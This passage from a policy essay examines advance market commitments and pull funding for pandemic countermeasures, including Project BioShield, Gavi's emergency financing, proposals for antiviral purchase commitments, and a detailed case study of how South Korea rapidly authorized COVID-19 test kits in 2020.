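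A contract can reduce the harm from both mistakes by splitting the trigger into two stages. An early warning might release enough money to start production, and the full order might follow once the threat was clearer. The first step is cheap for officials, but the supplier has to consider the chance that the full order never comes.

### Project BioShield and promises that last for decades

Project BioShield, the ten-year, $5.6 billion US fund, allowed the government to buy medical products without waiting for an attack. The health department could buy one once the Department of Homeland Security had found that the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent it worked against posed a material threat to the country. This removed the largest uncertainty for suppliers, because such a finding is far more likely than an attack.

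The fund supplied a stockpile through advance purchase agreements. It was not an AMC, because a firm could not claim money from it just by making a suitable product. The firm needed a contract with the department, which could fix the price and quantity up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. The contract could also pay up to half of its value for reaching milestones along the way.

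*The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, lists what the programme bought with its first ten years of funding.

| Threat | Purchases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 29 million doses of vaccine and two antibody treatments | $1.454 billion |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of vaccine and 1.7 million of an antiviral | $1.085 billion |
| Botulism | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476 million |
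| Radiation | Four drugs | $235 million |
| Nerve agents | An anticonvulsant | $58 million |

The first and largest contract failed. In November 2004 the department promised a small company, VaxGen, $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, to be delivered within three years. It ended the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. The failure cost the programme only about $2 million, because the rest was payable only on delivery, but the programme also lost two years. The department bought an older vaccine instead.

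The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the programme, reports in its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) that BioShield had supported 39 products and taken delivery of 27 by January 2026. Health workers have used two of the vaccines and six of the treatments in recent outbreaks, including smallpox vaccine against mpox. So BioShield did get products developed, or at least stockpiled, that had little other market. It is much harder to judge how much safer they made the country, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges.

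Over the ten years, Congress took back or redirected $2.291 billion of the fund, about 40% of the total, all from money the department had not yet committed to contracts. Most of it stayed in the same field, with $1.825 billion going to developing countermeasures, $304 million to basic research and $137 million to pandemic influenza. This may have been sensible if too few products were ready to buy. But it moved money from pull funding to push funding, and firms that had invested in the hope of a future BioShield contract had no say in the change.

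After 2013, Congress funded the programme annually, starting with $255 million for 2014. Developers told the Congressional Research Service that a multi-year fund made it easier to raise capital and to justify projects within their companies. The Service points out that the Defense Department and NASA manage long, complex purchases on annual budgets, and that the longer a fund lasts, the more opportunities later Congresses have to spend it on something else. Defence contractors, however, can usually expect their customer to buy something every year. A 2019 law authorised $7.1 billion for BioShield over ten years, but ASPR's *Project Bioshield* says that Congress has not appropriated that money, and the programme still depends on annual budgets.

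Recent decisions give firms little reason to expect those budgets to grow. The president's 2027 budget request would cut BioShield from $850 million to $725 million. It would also cut advanced research at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the ASPR division that manages BioShield, from $944 million to $654 million, while keeping pandemic influenza funding level. In August 2025, the health department announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

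In July 2026 the government's coordinating group for medical countermeasures estimated that BARDA needed $13.7 billion for 2027, according to ASPR (2026). That is about eight times what the president had requested for BARDA's programmes. The estimate came from agencies that would spend the money, so they had reason to set it high. Even so, a firm comparing the two figures could not tell which to plan around.

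A contract protects a supplier better than a budget line does, but not completely. The US government can normally end its contracts "for convenience". The firm then recovers its costs and some profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected to make later. When payment is due only in a disaster, nearly all the contract's value lies in that later profit, so such a contract would need terms that limit the government's right to cancel.

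A sponsor could also put the money beyond the reach of later governments. In the invented example, it would have to lock away the $1.5 billion top-up until a disaster came. Alternatively, it could place $1 billion in an independent fund earning 3% a year and use the interest to pay the $30 million reservation fee indefinitely. The fund would require less money, and the firm would receive the fee every year instead of waiting for a disaster. However, a legislature may be reluctant to give up control of $1 billion, and the fund would need trustees who could stop paying for an obsolete plant.

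### What ready vaccine factories would cost

In 2023, Glennerster and colleagues estimated that a worldwide capacity reservation programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year. To estimate its value, they first worked out how often pandemics occur. They used data on 476 epidemics since 1600 to estimate how severe an epidemic is likely to be. Most are small and a few are enormous, and this pattern has been fairly stable. They based the arrival rate on only the most recent 20 years of data, because medicine and travel have changed, and capped severity at the highest credible death rate for the 1918 flu. They found a yearly chance of about 1% for a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19, half the figure in the invented example.

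The paper then values the harm in dollars, counting each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and adding lost economic output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. Averaged over all years, pandemics cost the world $712 billion a year, including $519 billion from deaths.

The model compares an advance programme, which aims to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months, with a world that doesn't prepare but builds as many factories as it can as soon as a pandemic starts, before any vaccine is approved. It assumes an 80% chance that at least one vaccine works. Nobody knows in advance which one it will be, so only 30% of the capacity for a successful type of vaccine can produce it at once. Another 40% can switch to it, after two months for mRNA vaccines and six months for others, and the remaining 30% is wasted.

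Under these assumptions, the world finishes vaccinating about seven months sooner.

| Present value | With advance capacity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, after rental income | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Benefit | $785 billion | $246 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion |

The gain of $504 billion includes only the next serious pandemic, and it stays positive under large changes in the assumptions. If pandemics are half as likely as assumed, the gain is $293 billion, and they would have to be about twenty times less likely for the programme to lose money. A programme half the size, costing $30 billion at the start, would gain $303 billion, so governments unwilling to spend the full sum could get more than half of the benefit for half of the price.

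The assumption about rental income is more doubtful. The model assumes that owners can recover 70% of the cost by renting the spare factories to drug companies between pandemics, but it is hard to see who would need so much extra capacity for routine vaccines. Without rental income, the paper's cost formula gives a total roughly $100 billion higher. The programme would still gain about $400 billion, but legislatures would have to approve more than three times as much spending in years without a pandemic.

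Glennerster and colleagues would write the contracts for capacity instead of doses, because a fixed order of doses gives a firm little reason to hurry and makes other buyers wait longer. A larger factory can supply the first buyer sooner and then supply the next.

### Money that is ready when an outbreak starts

Gavi has approached the problem from the buyer's side. Its article *How day zero financing could help protect the world* cites an International Monetary Fund study that attributed 60–75% of poorer countries' delay in receiving COVID-19 vaccines to signing contracts later than rich countries. COVAX could not sign contracts until it had donors' money. Gavi's Day Zero Financing Facility is meant to provide up to $2.5 billion quickly in the next emergency. It includes a First Response Fund of up to $500 million, which Gavi's board approved in December 2023, and a $2 billion credit line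 from development banks.

Gavi can spend this money "at risk", on a vaccine that may fail or that countries may not need. The facility removes one cause of late calls because Gavi can sign a contract before donors have met to discuss it. The facility had an early test in August 2024, when WHO declared mpox an international emergency. P4H's *Mpox challenges Gavi's new pandemic fund* reported soon afterwards that Gavi had not yet drawn on the money, but Gavi used the First Response Fund before the end of the year.

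Money available in an emergency cannot buy a vaccine that nobody has developed. In June 2026 UNICEF and Gavi asked manufacturers about their plans for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. Gavi has since agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a candidate from the Serum Institute of India and the University of Oxford. The agreement gave the Serum Institute a reason to produce the vaccine during the emergency, but it could not have influenced anyone's research before June, because no firm knew that Gavi would make such an offer. To influence research before an outbreak, Gavi would have to publish its terms between outbreaks.

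Gavi's own funding also depends on governments keeping their promises. In July 2026, it welcomed an announcement that the United States intended to release $600 million, which Congress had appropriated for 2025 and 2026. Some of the money for 2025 was therefore still unpaid after that year had ended.

### The proposal for antivirals

A broad-spectrum antiviral is a drug that works against many related viruses, so a firm could develop it before anyone knew which virus would cause the next pandemic. Pfizer's experience shows why few firms do. The company found a promising drug during the SARS outbreak that began in 2002 and shelved it when the outbreak ended. It resumed the work after COVID-19 appeared, and the resulting drug, Paxlovid, reached patients almost two years into the pandemic.

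In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, called for BARDA to offer advance purchase commitments for such antivirals. They write for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and worry that AI may make biological weapons easier to create while defences still depend on slow physical work such as manufacturing. They also want Congress to fund stockpiles and "warm-base" factories, which keep running so that they can expand quickly. Their recommendation on antivirals is one sentence long and gives no price, quantity or specification.

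The Market Shaping Accelerator's memo estimates that an award of $3.5 billion would cover research, some production capacity, a stockpile of 20 million doses for 20 years and another 60 million doses in an outbreak. Most of these items do not depend on an outbreak, so the firm would not rely entirely on one for its revenue. The drug would last five years on the shelf, so the firm would have to fill the stockpile about four times. Each government would receive doses in proportion to its contribution, which gives it a reason to join instead of relying on others.

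The memo estimates the expected benefit at $3.7 trillion, about a thousand times the cost. That looks optimistic. The estimate is more than 40% of all the harm that Glennerster and colleagues expect from the next serious pandemic, and the memo's plan would have only 80 million doses available to prevent it. The figure makes sense only if the drug blocks transmission and health workers can deliver it early enough to stop most pandemics from growing. But the plan would be worthwhile even with a much smaller benefit, since 1% of the estimate would still be about ten times the cost.

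Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, said in August 2024 that it aimed to set up an international AMC for these drugs. The US government has so far chosen a prize. In August 2026 ASPR (2026) announced the first nine winners of BARDA's SMART Antiviral Prize and raised the total from $100 million to $150 million. Each winner receives $2.5 million for early laboratory work on drugs against the virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. The prize may produce good candidates, but it does not oblige the government to buy the finished drug. A company deciding whether to pay for large clinical trials would therefore face the same uncertain market that led Pfizer to stop.

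## How South Korea built up COVID-19 testing in early 2020

A diagnostic test takes much less time to develop than a vaccine or an antiviral, so a government can still influence what firms make after an outbreak begins, even if it promised nothing in advance. South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, authorized a company's test on 4 February and could test about 20,000 people a day by early March. Korean officials credit much of this speed to reforms they made after an outbreak of a related virus in 2015.

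### The MERS outbreak

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from Bahrain with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, and visited three hospitals before any doctor suspected it. The resulting outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, according to The Japan Times. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) gives 36 deaths, probably from an earlier count. Doctors had no vaccine or drug against the virus, so they had to stop it by finding and isolating patients. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that five people infected 153 of the 186, so a single late diagnosis could do a lot of harm.

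The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), the national public health agency, did all the testing itself at first. It brought in 17 regional government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. In early June the number of tests was still rising even though new cases were falling, which suggests that the laboratories had not kept up with demand.

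The private laboratories also had no approved test. They had to rely on products that companies sold for research only, and officials lost time working out which were accurate enough for patients.

### The reforms

The change that mattered most to test makers came in June 2016, when South Korea added emergency use authorization to its medical device rules. Ordinary approval requires clinical trials, so nobody has an approved test for a new virus. Under the new rules, KCDC can instead ask the drug regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, for an emergency authorization. Kim notes that the rules cover devices such as test kits, but not vaccines or drugs.

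According to Kim, KCDC announced the first authorizations under this power on 12 August 2016, for MERS and Zika kits together. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *EUA (Emergency Use Authorization) Process for COVID-19 in Korea* (2020) mentions only MERS, and other accounts mention only Zika. Choi's *New Coronavirus Testing at Private Hospitals from the 7th* reported at the time that the two agencies also counted MERS and Zika together, describing the first COVID-19 authorization as the second use of the power.

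Private laboratories therefore had some practice before 2020. In December 2016, Chang, Lee and colleagues invited 36 of them to test prepared samples of Zika and MERS viruses. Thirty-three returned results for Zika and 25 for MERS, with few errors (*External Quality Assessment of Molecular Diagnostics for Zika Virus*, 2019).

KCDC also set up a standing body in which officials and private experts met between outbreaks, and a national system for accrediting laboratories that test for infectious diseases. KCDC gained more authority over local governments and private hospitals, and an emergency centre staffed around the clock.

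Lee reports that the government also increased its budget for infectious diseases from $58 million in 2015 to $135 million in 2016, with about half of the 2016 total going to research. Lee believes this push funding helped make the tests of 2020 possible, but the figures do not show how much it contributed. The largest item, $37 million, bought antivirals and protective equipment, and the $21 million for new technologies had to cover vaccines as well as test kits.

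### January 2020

On 17 December 2019, KCDC's laboratory team for outbreaks of unknown diseases ran an exercise on a hypothetical new coronavirus, two weeks before officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. According to *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, the exercise persuaded the team that it needed a test able to detect any coronavirus. The team had one ready by the time the first suspected patient arrived on 7 January. On 19 January the test was positive for a traveller from Wuhan at Incheon airport, and the virus's genetic sequence matched the one China had published a week earlier.

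This general test could not distinguish the new virus from other coronaviruses, so KCDC had to sequence every positive sample. On 13 January, WHO posted a faster test designed for the new virus, which KCDC adapted and passed on to its regional laboratories. By 31 January, 19 public institutions could use it.

KCDC expected to need more capacity than the public laboratories had. On 27 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday, it summoned more than 20 medical companies to a meeting room in Seoul's main railway station. The country had four confirmed cases, and still had four on 30 January according to KCDC's *Updates on the confirmed cases (as of 30 Jan.) of novel Coronavirus* (2020). Officials told the companies they needed a test immediately and promised swift authorization. Lee Hyuk-min of the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine, who attended, recalled the message as "so hurry up and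 develop the kits". Neither Lee nor The Japan Times mentions a promise to buy anything.

On 28 January KCDC published a notice inviting companies to submit kits for evaluation, and on 29 January it disclosed its own test method. On 4 February the ministry authorized the first kit, from a Seoul company called Kogene Biotech. It authorized a second, from Seegene, on 12 February.

A company could work this fast because it had little to invent. In the terms used earlier, the product was very close to market. The tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until a machine can detect it. To adapt a PCR test to a new virus, a company mainly needs new primers, short pieces of DNA that match the virus. China had published the genome, and KCDC had published a working method. A Kogene executive told The Japan Times that this disclosure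 had helped companies develop tests faster.

### How a kit qualified

A company first applied to KCDC. The ministry checked the company's documents, including the results of its own performance tests. KCDC and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine, the professional body for doctors who run clinical laboratories, then compared the kit's results with those of KCDC's method. A kit passed if it performed at least as well. After a review by outside experts, KCDC asked the ministry to authorize the kit.

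KCDC's method therefore served as the specification, and from 29 January any company could see what its product had to match. Officials can set a relative standard like this quickly, because they need only a working test of their own and do not have to agree on a minimum accuracy. But if KCDC's method had missed many infections, a kit with the same fault could have passed.

In the spring, KCDC and the ministry used a numerical standard for a different product, a rapid test for patients who needed emergency surgery. The test had to give a result within an hour, detect at least 95% of infections, and correctly clear at least 97% of uninfected people.

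Sources disagree about how thorough the evaluation was. The ministry says it covered clinical performance, but *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2* (Hur, Park and colleagues, 2020) says the kits came into use without clinical validation. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators compared each kit with KCDC's method but did not require the clinical trials that ordinary approval involves. Lee Hyuk-min conceded that a kit approved in a week is not as good as one that has been through a year of trials.

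Most applicants did not get authorization, at least at first. By 22 May, companies had submitted 64 products, of which six were authorized and ten were still under evaluation, according to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020). The process was open to any company for only a month, because KCDC stopped taking applications for ordinary kits on 28 February.

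Laboratories also had to qualify. KCDC asked for volunteers among medical institutions, the Society trained their staff, and each laboratory had to analyse a set of prepared samples correctly. On 7 February, 47 institutions that had passed began testing patients. They could use only authorized kits, which avoided the uncertainty about research products that had slowed testing for MERS.

### From 2,000 tests a day to 20,000

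Testing was small in scale until 7 February. KCDC's *The updates on novel Coronavirus in Korea* (2020) gives a total of 885 people tested by 6 February. A week later, the total was 5,797, including 670 people still waiting for a result, according to KCDC's *The briefing (Feb. 13th) on COVID-19 in Republic of Korea* (2020).

The new kits and laboratories were only part of the reason for this jump. The government also changed its guidelines to let doctors test people who had not been to China, according to Asia Economy's *Changes in Medical Guidelines to Allow Testing Without Traveling to China*. The same article said that capacity would rise to 2,000 tests a day on 7 February but still not meet demand. Kim Heung-soon reported in *New Coronavirus Tests Conducted at 124 Public Health Centers* that people could get tested at these centres from that day, and that the government planned to cover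 the cost.

On 18 February KCDC reported the country's 31st case, a member of the Shincheonji Church in the southeastern city of Daegu. Two days later officials began testing about 9,000 members of the church there, and around the same time 31 more medical institutions joined the testing network. Only Kogene and Seegene had authorized kits when the outbreak began. Two more companies, SolGent and SD Biosensor, received authorization on 27 February.

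By 10 March Daegu had tested almost all of the church's roughly 10,000 local members, and about 40% of them, or about 4,000 people, were infected. They made up nearly half of all the cases the country had found by late March. New cases nationwide peaked at 909 a day around the end of February and were down to 87 on 18 March.

Testing was only part of the reason for this fall. Officials also traced contacts and isolated patients, and many people stayed at home. But officials needed tests to identify the thousands of infected church members, some of whom had no symptoms, before they could isolate them. If KCDC had waited for the Daegu outbreak before calling in the companies, and the companies had again needed eight days, the first kit would have arrived at about the time of the peak.

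By 9 March, South Korea had 118 laboratories, 95 of them outside government, that could together run about 20,000 tests a day. The country had done 338,036 tests by 23 March, according to Kim, Sung and colleagues in *COVID-19 Testing in South Korea*. They saw the six-hour wait for each result as a weakness, and noted that American regulators had by then authorized two tests that took about 45 minutes.

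### Shortages

The government worried that kits would run out, but companies increased production faster than it expected. By 25 March they had supplied hospitals with enough kits for about 530,000 tests and held another 70,000 in stock. The five authorized manufacturers could make enough kits to test 150,000 people a day, more than seven times what the laboratories could use. Lee reports that the government offered small and medium-sized companies another $8 million to develop and produce kits.

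Laboratories ran short of the separate reagents needed to extract the virus's genetic material from patients' samples before a PCR test. Lee Jung-yoon's *Supply Disruption of COVID-19 Diagnostic Reagents* reported that a senior health official acknowledged on 1 March that supplies had been disrupted. The Swiss company Roche had redirected deliveries to China at China's request, leaving too little for a large private laboratory that used Seegene's kit. Officials negotiated with Roche and began work on substitutes.

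Making more of one product therefore did not guarantee more tests. A promise to buy only test kits would not have solved this problem, because kit makers did not control all the materials laboratories needed.

### Checks after release

Because the kits had passed only a short evaluation, KCDC kept checking them while they were in use. At first, laboratories had to show that their results matched the government's on an initial set of patient samples.

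In late March KCDC required all 118 laboratories to take part in a larger check, described in *Nationwide External Quality Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Molecular Testing, South Korea* (Sung, Han and colleagues, 2020). Each laboratory received ten samples without knowing what they contained. Eight held the new virus at different concentrations, one held a common cold coronavirus and one held neither. Of the 118 laboratories, 110 (93.2%) got every result right, not counting the weakest of the samples that imitated fluid from the lungs, which was excluded because 25 laboratories got it wrong.

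All eight laboratories that made errors used Seegene's kit, and they made errors only on the lung samples. Sung and colleagues could not tell whether the kit was less sensitive or the samples caused the errors. They had heated the virus to make it safe and added a chemical to thin the mucus, and either step might have interfered with the test. The laboratories with errors had to review their procedures, and those that took part in a follow-up a month later all produced acceptable results.

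Hur and colleagues compared four of the kits at a Seoul hospital, using 27 samples from two patients. They counted a sample as positive if at least one kit detected the virus.

| Company | Date of authorization | Laboratories using the kit in late March | Positive samples detected at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogene Biotech | 4 February | 67 | 14 of 17 |
| Seegene | 12 February | 38 | 18 of 20 |
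| SolGent | 27 February | 1 | Not tested |
| SD Biosensor | 27 February | 6 | 20 of 20 |
| BioSewoom | 13 March | 1 | 15 of 20 |
| BioCore | 8 May | None | Not tested |

The other five laboratories in the March check were public and used their own tests. In the hospital comparison, Seegene's kit did slightly better than Kogene's, the reverse of the March result, so there is little reason to think either was clearly worse. The kits disagreed only on samples containing very little virus, and none gave a positive result for another respiratory virus. The comparison included only two patients, too few to rank the kits, but together with the March results it suggests that the rapid authorizations did not let through a seriously defective product.

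### The growth to 850,000 tests a day

Capacity continued to rise for two years and reached about 850,000 tests a day by February 2022. Most of the growth came from independent clinical laboratories, which are companies that analyse samples for hospitals and public health centres. They carried out 85.6% of the country's PCR tests up to April 2022, according to *The experience and reflections of GC labs as an independent clinical laboratory* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

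GC Labs, one of the largest of these companies, did about 28 times as many tests in March 2022 as in March 2020. To do so, it increased its testing staff 22-fold but expanded its space and equipment no more than fourfold. It already had couriers across the country and a computer system for reporting results, whereas hospitals had to find room and staff for testing while also treating patients.

Laboratories also saved work by pooling, which means mixing samples from several people and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each person separately. If one person in 100 carries the virus and the laboratory uses pools of five, about 5% of pools will be positive, so it needs about 25 tests for every 100 people. If half the people are infected, nearly every pool is positive and the laboratory needs about 117 tests, more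 than the 100 it would need without pooling.

GC Labs began pooling samples in May 2020. After the government offered free tests to people without symptoms in December 2020, pooled tests grew to more than half of the company's work, and to more than 80% by August 2021. The share fell in early 2022, when the Omicron variant spread and contacts of known cases needed individual tests. By March 2022, more than half of GC Labs' results were positive. That month the government began to accept rapid antigen tests done by doctors as confirmation of infection, and demand for PCR tests dropped.

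### Exports

By then South Korean companies had long been selling tests abroad. By 25 March 2020 the ministry had approved 18 products for export to more than 30 countries. By 20 May it had approved 73, and companies were exporting enough tests for about 56 million people to around 110 countries. At home, the makers of the six authorized kits had supplied enough tests for 1.31 million people, and laboratories had used enough of them for about 760,000. Exports were more than 40 times domestic supply.

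Lee puts exports at $132 million in the first 20 days of April, up from $50 million. The government also donated kits as aid. It had received requests from 117 countries to buy tests or receive them free.

The export total includes more than the PCR kits that South Korea used itself. Of the 73 products, 23 were immunological tests, which detect the body's response to the virus or the virus's proteins. The makers of the six authorized kits had reported that they could produce enough to test at most 150,000 people a day. Even if they had produced that much every day since 4 February, they would have made only enough for about 16 million people. Unless that output figure excludes production for export, most of the tests sold abroad must have been products that had not passed KCDC's evaluation.

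Permission to export did not guarantee quality. *Poor sensitivity of "AccuPower SARS-CoV-2 real time RT-PCR kit" (Bioneer, South Korea)* found that a Korean kit sold in Ecuador, Mexico and Colombia missed too many infections. The kit was on sale despite having no emergency authorization from either South Korea or the United States. In May 2020 the ministry said it would move both the emergency kits and the exported ones to formal approval, partly to protect the reputation of Korean tests abroad.

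## Whether South Korea made an advance market commitment

South Korea's testing programme had several features of an AMC. KCDC published a standard, any company could try to meet it, and those that did could sell their kits to laboratories. But an AMC also requires a binding promise to pay, and there is little evidence that the government made one.

### How the programme compares with the definition

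| Part of an AMC | South Korea in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Specification | Yes. A kit had to perform at least as well as KCDC's own method |
| Open to any supplier | Yes, but only from 28 January to 28 February |
| Independent judge | Partly. KCDC and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine evaluated the kits, and the drug regulator authorized them |
| Stated price or top-up | None known |
| Fixed sum behind the promise | None known |
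| Tail price | None known |

The programme was open in practice as well as in its rules. By mid-March 2020, more than 40 companies had applied for authorization besides the five that already had it, according to Korea Biomedical Review. That is about twice as many as KCDC had invited to its January meeting.

KCDC was a less independent judge than an AMC would have, because it evaluated kits that it also wanted. But unlike an AMC's sponsor, it had nothing to gain from rejecting a good kit. It was under more pressure to accept a poor one, because it needed tests quickly.

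A company that passed received temporary permission to sell. Choi reported on 4 February that the first kit would go to private institutions chosen by KCDC, and that its use might end when the outbreak did. The permission was therefore worth only what laboratories would pay for kits before then.

### Whether officials promised to buy

Most accounts of the meeting on 27 January, including the one in The Japan Times, mention a promise to approve tests quickly but not a promise to buy them. Dyer (2021), in a survey of South Korea's pandemic response, also mentions only rapid approval.

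One report, *Excessive worries over new coronavirus add confusion at hospitals* (Song and Park, 2020), goes further. Published the day after the meeting, it quotes an unnamed official at a diagnostics company who recalled KCDC saying that it would work with the private sector to produce and supply a kit "and to purchase it".

This remark deserves some weight because the official made it before anyone knew that the programme would succeed. But it is a single sentence, reported second-hand, with no price, quantity or time limit. A company could not have used it to work out P or Q in the investment condition, or enforced it in court. KCDC may have meant only that public laboratories would need kits. According to Song and Park, the country then had only about 1,000 kits for the general coronavirus test.

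In *Facing Covid-19*, Lyou, a company lawyer in Seoul, makes the stronger claim that by late January the government, with help from private companies, had developed a six-hour test kit and "ordered their mass production". Lyou gives no source, and the dates do not fit well. KCDC and the Society had developed the six-hour test together as a laboratory method and disclosed it to companies, as Lee Tak-sun (2020) reported in *6-hour test kit targeting 2019-nCoV developed in Korea*. Public laboratories began using it on 31 January, and no company had an authorized kit until 4 February. The government could have ordered kits before authorizing them, but Lyou may have mistaken the call to develop kits for an order to buy them.

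No purchase contract from these weeks has been found. If one exists, it is most likely to be in the companies' accounts or the records of the Public Procurement Service, the central government's buying agency. A contract that offered a stated price to any qualifying company would change how the case is classified.

One manufacturer's account suggests that there was no such contract. In July 2020 the chief executive of SolGent, which had about 60 employees at its head office, gave a presentation on the company's help from the state (You (2020), *Case of the Korean Government's Support for Small and Medium Businesses*). A ministry had arranged for Samsung Electronics to reorganise SolGent's factory and develop plastic tubes that SolGent was struggling to import from Germany. Weekly output rose from 3,000 kits in March to 15,000, enough for 1.5 million tests. The state export bank had provided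 a cheap loan, and the Public Procurement Service had helped SolGent register as a supplier to the United Nations. The presentation doesn't mention a large government order, though SolGent would have had good reason to include one.

In early 2022, during the Omicron wave, the government's drug regulator reached formal supply agreements with three manufacturers of rapid tests to secure 7.5 million home tests a day, according to ZUM News' *Korean gov't ensures supply of 7.5 mn units*. These agreements were not an AMC either, because they were with named companies and the product already existed.

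### How the state paid for tests

Manufacturers had reason to expect sales even without a purchase promise, because the state paid for patients' tests. Asia Economy's *Full Government Coverage for 'Wuhan Pneumonia' Treatment Costs* reported on 29 January that national health insurance covered part of the bill for suspected cases, and that central or local government paid the patient's share. It put the price of a genetic test at well over 100,000 won.

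Insurance began covering the new PCR test on 7 February, according to Gunsan City's official Q&A on testing rules, *코로나19 검사 개정 관련 Q&A* (2023). Kim Heung-soon reported that the government said that day it would pay 80,000 won, then about $67, for each of two samples, one from the upper airways and one from the lower. In a later article, *50% Reduction in COVID-19 Testing Fees*, Kim confirms that insurance and government budgets had covered the full cost of diagnostic tests since 7 February.

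These payments resemble a top-up in that the state paid only when someone used a test. But the fee went to the hospital or laboratory, and the kit manufacturer still had to find customers and agree on a price with them. Nobody guaranteed a quantity, and there was no fixed fund for companies to compete for. The insurance listing also came three days after the first kit qualified, so companies had to begin work before they knew the fee.

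The potential revenue from testing was small at first. In early February, the country could test about 3,000 people a day. If every patient had given both samples, the fees would have come to 480 million won a day, or about $400,000, and laboratories had to pay for kits, staff and equipment out of this. Companies that invested in January must have expected the epidemic to grow, or hoped to sell abroad. The insurer and the state had spent about 1.7 trillion won on PCR tests by November 2022, but nobody could have counted on that when there were four cases.

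### What it means to create a market

Some writers describe the programme in terms that suggest a purchase promise. In a 2020 Project Syndicate article, Silva and Braunstein wrote that South Korea's government acted quickly "to create a market" for tests. As evidence, they cite the country's capacity of 15,000 tests a day, its drive-through centres and its total of more than 300,000 tests by 20 March. They do not mention a contract or a price. They recommend AMCs as one tool for a future international body to prepare for pandemics. They also argue that governments should not rely on creating markets after an outbreak has begun, as South Korea did.

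In *Republic of Korea's COVID-19 Preparedness and Response*, a World Bank discussion paper, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2020) credit the government with "guaranteeing" the availability of test kits in laboratories. This assures users that they can get kits, but doesn't assure manufacturers that someone will buy them. They also praise South Korea's "single purchaser", but this is the national insurer, which pays hospitals and clinics for care.

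A government can create a market by allowing companies to sell a product, by paying people's bills when they use it, or by promising in advance to buy it. South Korea clearly did the first two. Only the third would make the programme an AMC, and the only evidence for it is a remark that Song and Park quote. The programme is best described as fast, open approval combined with ordinary health insurance.

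### If the outbreak had ended at four cases

The difference between these arrangements would have been obvious if the virus had disappeared at the end of January. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $300,000 developing a kit and $200,000 making its first 50,000 tests, at $4 each. It can sell tests for $10 each, and will sell a million if the outbreak spreads.

| Arrangement | Company's loss if the outbreak ends | Government's loss if the outbreak ends | Chance of spread at which the company breaks even |
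|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approval and insurance, as in South Korea | $500,000 | Staff time | 8% |
| The same, with a top-up of $5 a test | $500,000 | Staff time | 4.5% |
| The same, with a guaranteed purchase of 50,000 tests at $10 | None | $500,000 | Any |

The first figure in the last column comes from comparing the possible gain and loss. If the outbreak spreads, the company earns $6 on each of a million tests, minus its $300,000 development cost, for a profit of $5.7 million. If the outbreak ends, the company loses $500,000. It breaks even on average when the chance of spread is about 8%. A top-up raises the possible profit to $10.7 million, so the company will accept a lower chance of spread, but it doesn't reduce the loss if nobody needs the tests. Only the guaranteed purchase shifts that loss to the government, which would be left with 50,000 useless tests.

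South Korean companies carried this risk. SolGent's chief executive recalled that the company "had no choice but to worry about the development cost". Korea Biomedical Review reported that by mid-March manufacturers had made enough authorized kits to test about 523,000 people, and that kits for about 141,000 (27%) were still in stock. In May, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety reported stock for another 190,000 people. If the government had guaranteed purchases, it might have owned those kits.

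Companies could bear the risk because it was small and would not last long. A test kit takes weeks to develop, and anyone following the news from Wuhan in January 2020 must have thought the virus had more than an 8% chance of spreading. A company that failed to sell at home might also have found buyers in China. The owner of the spare vaccine plant, by contrast, might wait decades for a sale.

### Companies that started before the meeting

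Several companies had begun work before officials asked them to. Seegene's chief executive told Korea Biomedical Review that the company started in mid-January, using the published genetic sequence of the virus. At about the same time, SolGent chose the genes its test would detect, after one of its agents in China suggested making a kit. SD Biosensor also began in January and expected the United States to become its biggest export market (Medical Xpress, 2020).

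The dates of other companies' announcements also suggest that work began before the meeting. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety says it took seven days to authorize the first kit, counting from an application on 29 January. That was two days after the meeting and the same day that KCDC disclosed its test method. The applicant, Kogene, had probably started before the meeting, although it may have applied before its kit was finished. On 30 January another company, TCM Life Sciences, announced that it had finished developing its reagent (Yoo, *TCM Life Sciences Completes Development of Novel Coronavirus Diagnostic Reagent*). It was still not among the six companies with authorized kits in May.

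Companies had commercial reasons to present themselves as quick to act, and most of these accounts date from after the programme had become famous. But TCM's announcement dates from January, and several companies probably could not have had kits ready within days if they had all started on 27 January. A purchase promise made at the meeting could not have caused work that was already under way, though it could have persuaded companies to make more kits or slower rivals to start making them.

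Investors also expected sales. On the morning of 29 January, shares in LabGenomics, a diagnostics company, rose 11%. Yoo linked the rise to a brokerage analyst's prediction that test makers would benefit from the outbreak before vaccine or drug developers. The analyst expected the government to use emergency authorization again, as it had for MERS and Zika. The prospect of approval therefore helped attract investors to the companies before any COVID-19 kit had qualified.

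### The comparison with Zika

South Korea had used the same authorization system for Zika in 2016, when securing kits and preparing private laboratories took about 60 days. For COVID-19 this took 10 days, from KCDC's notice on 28 January to the start of testing in medical institutions on 7 February.

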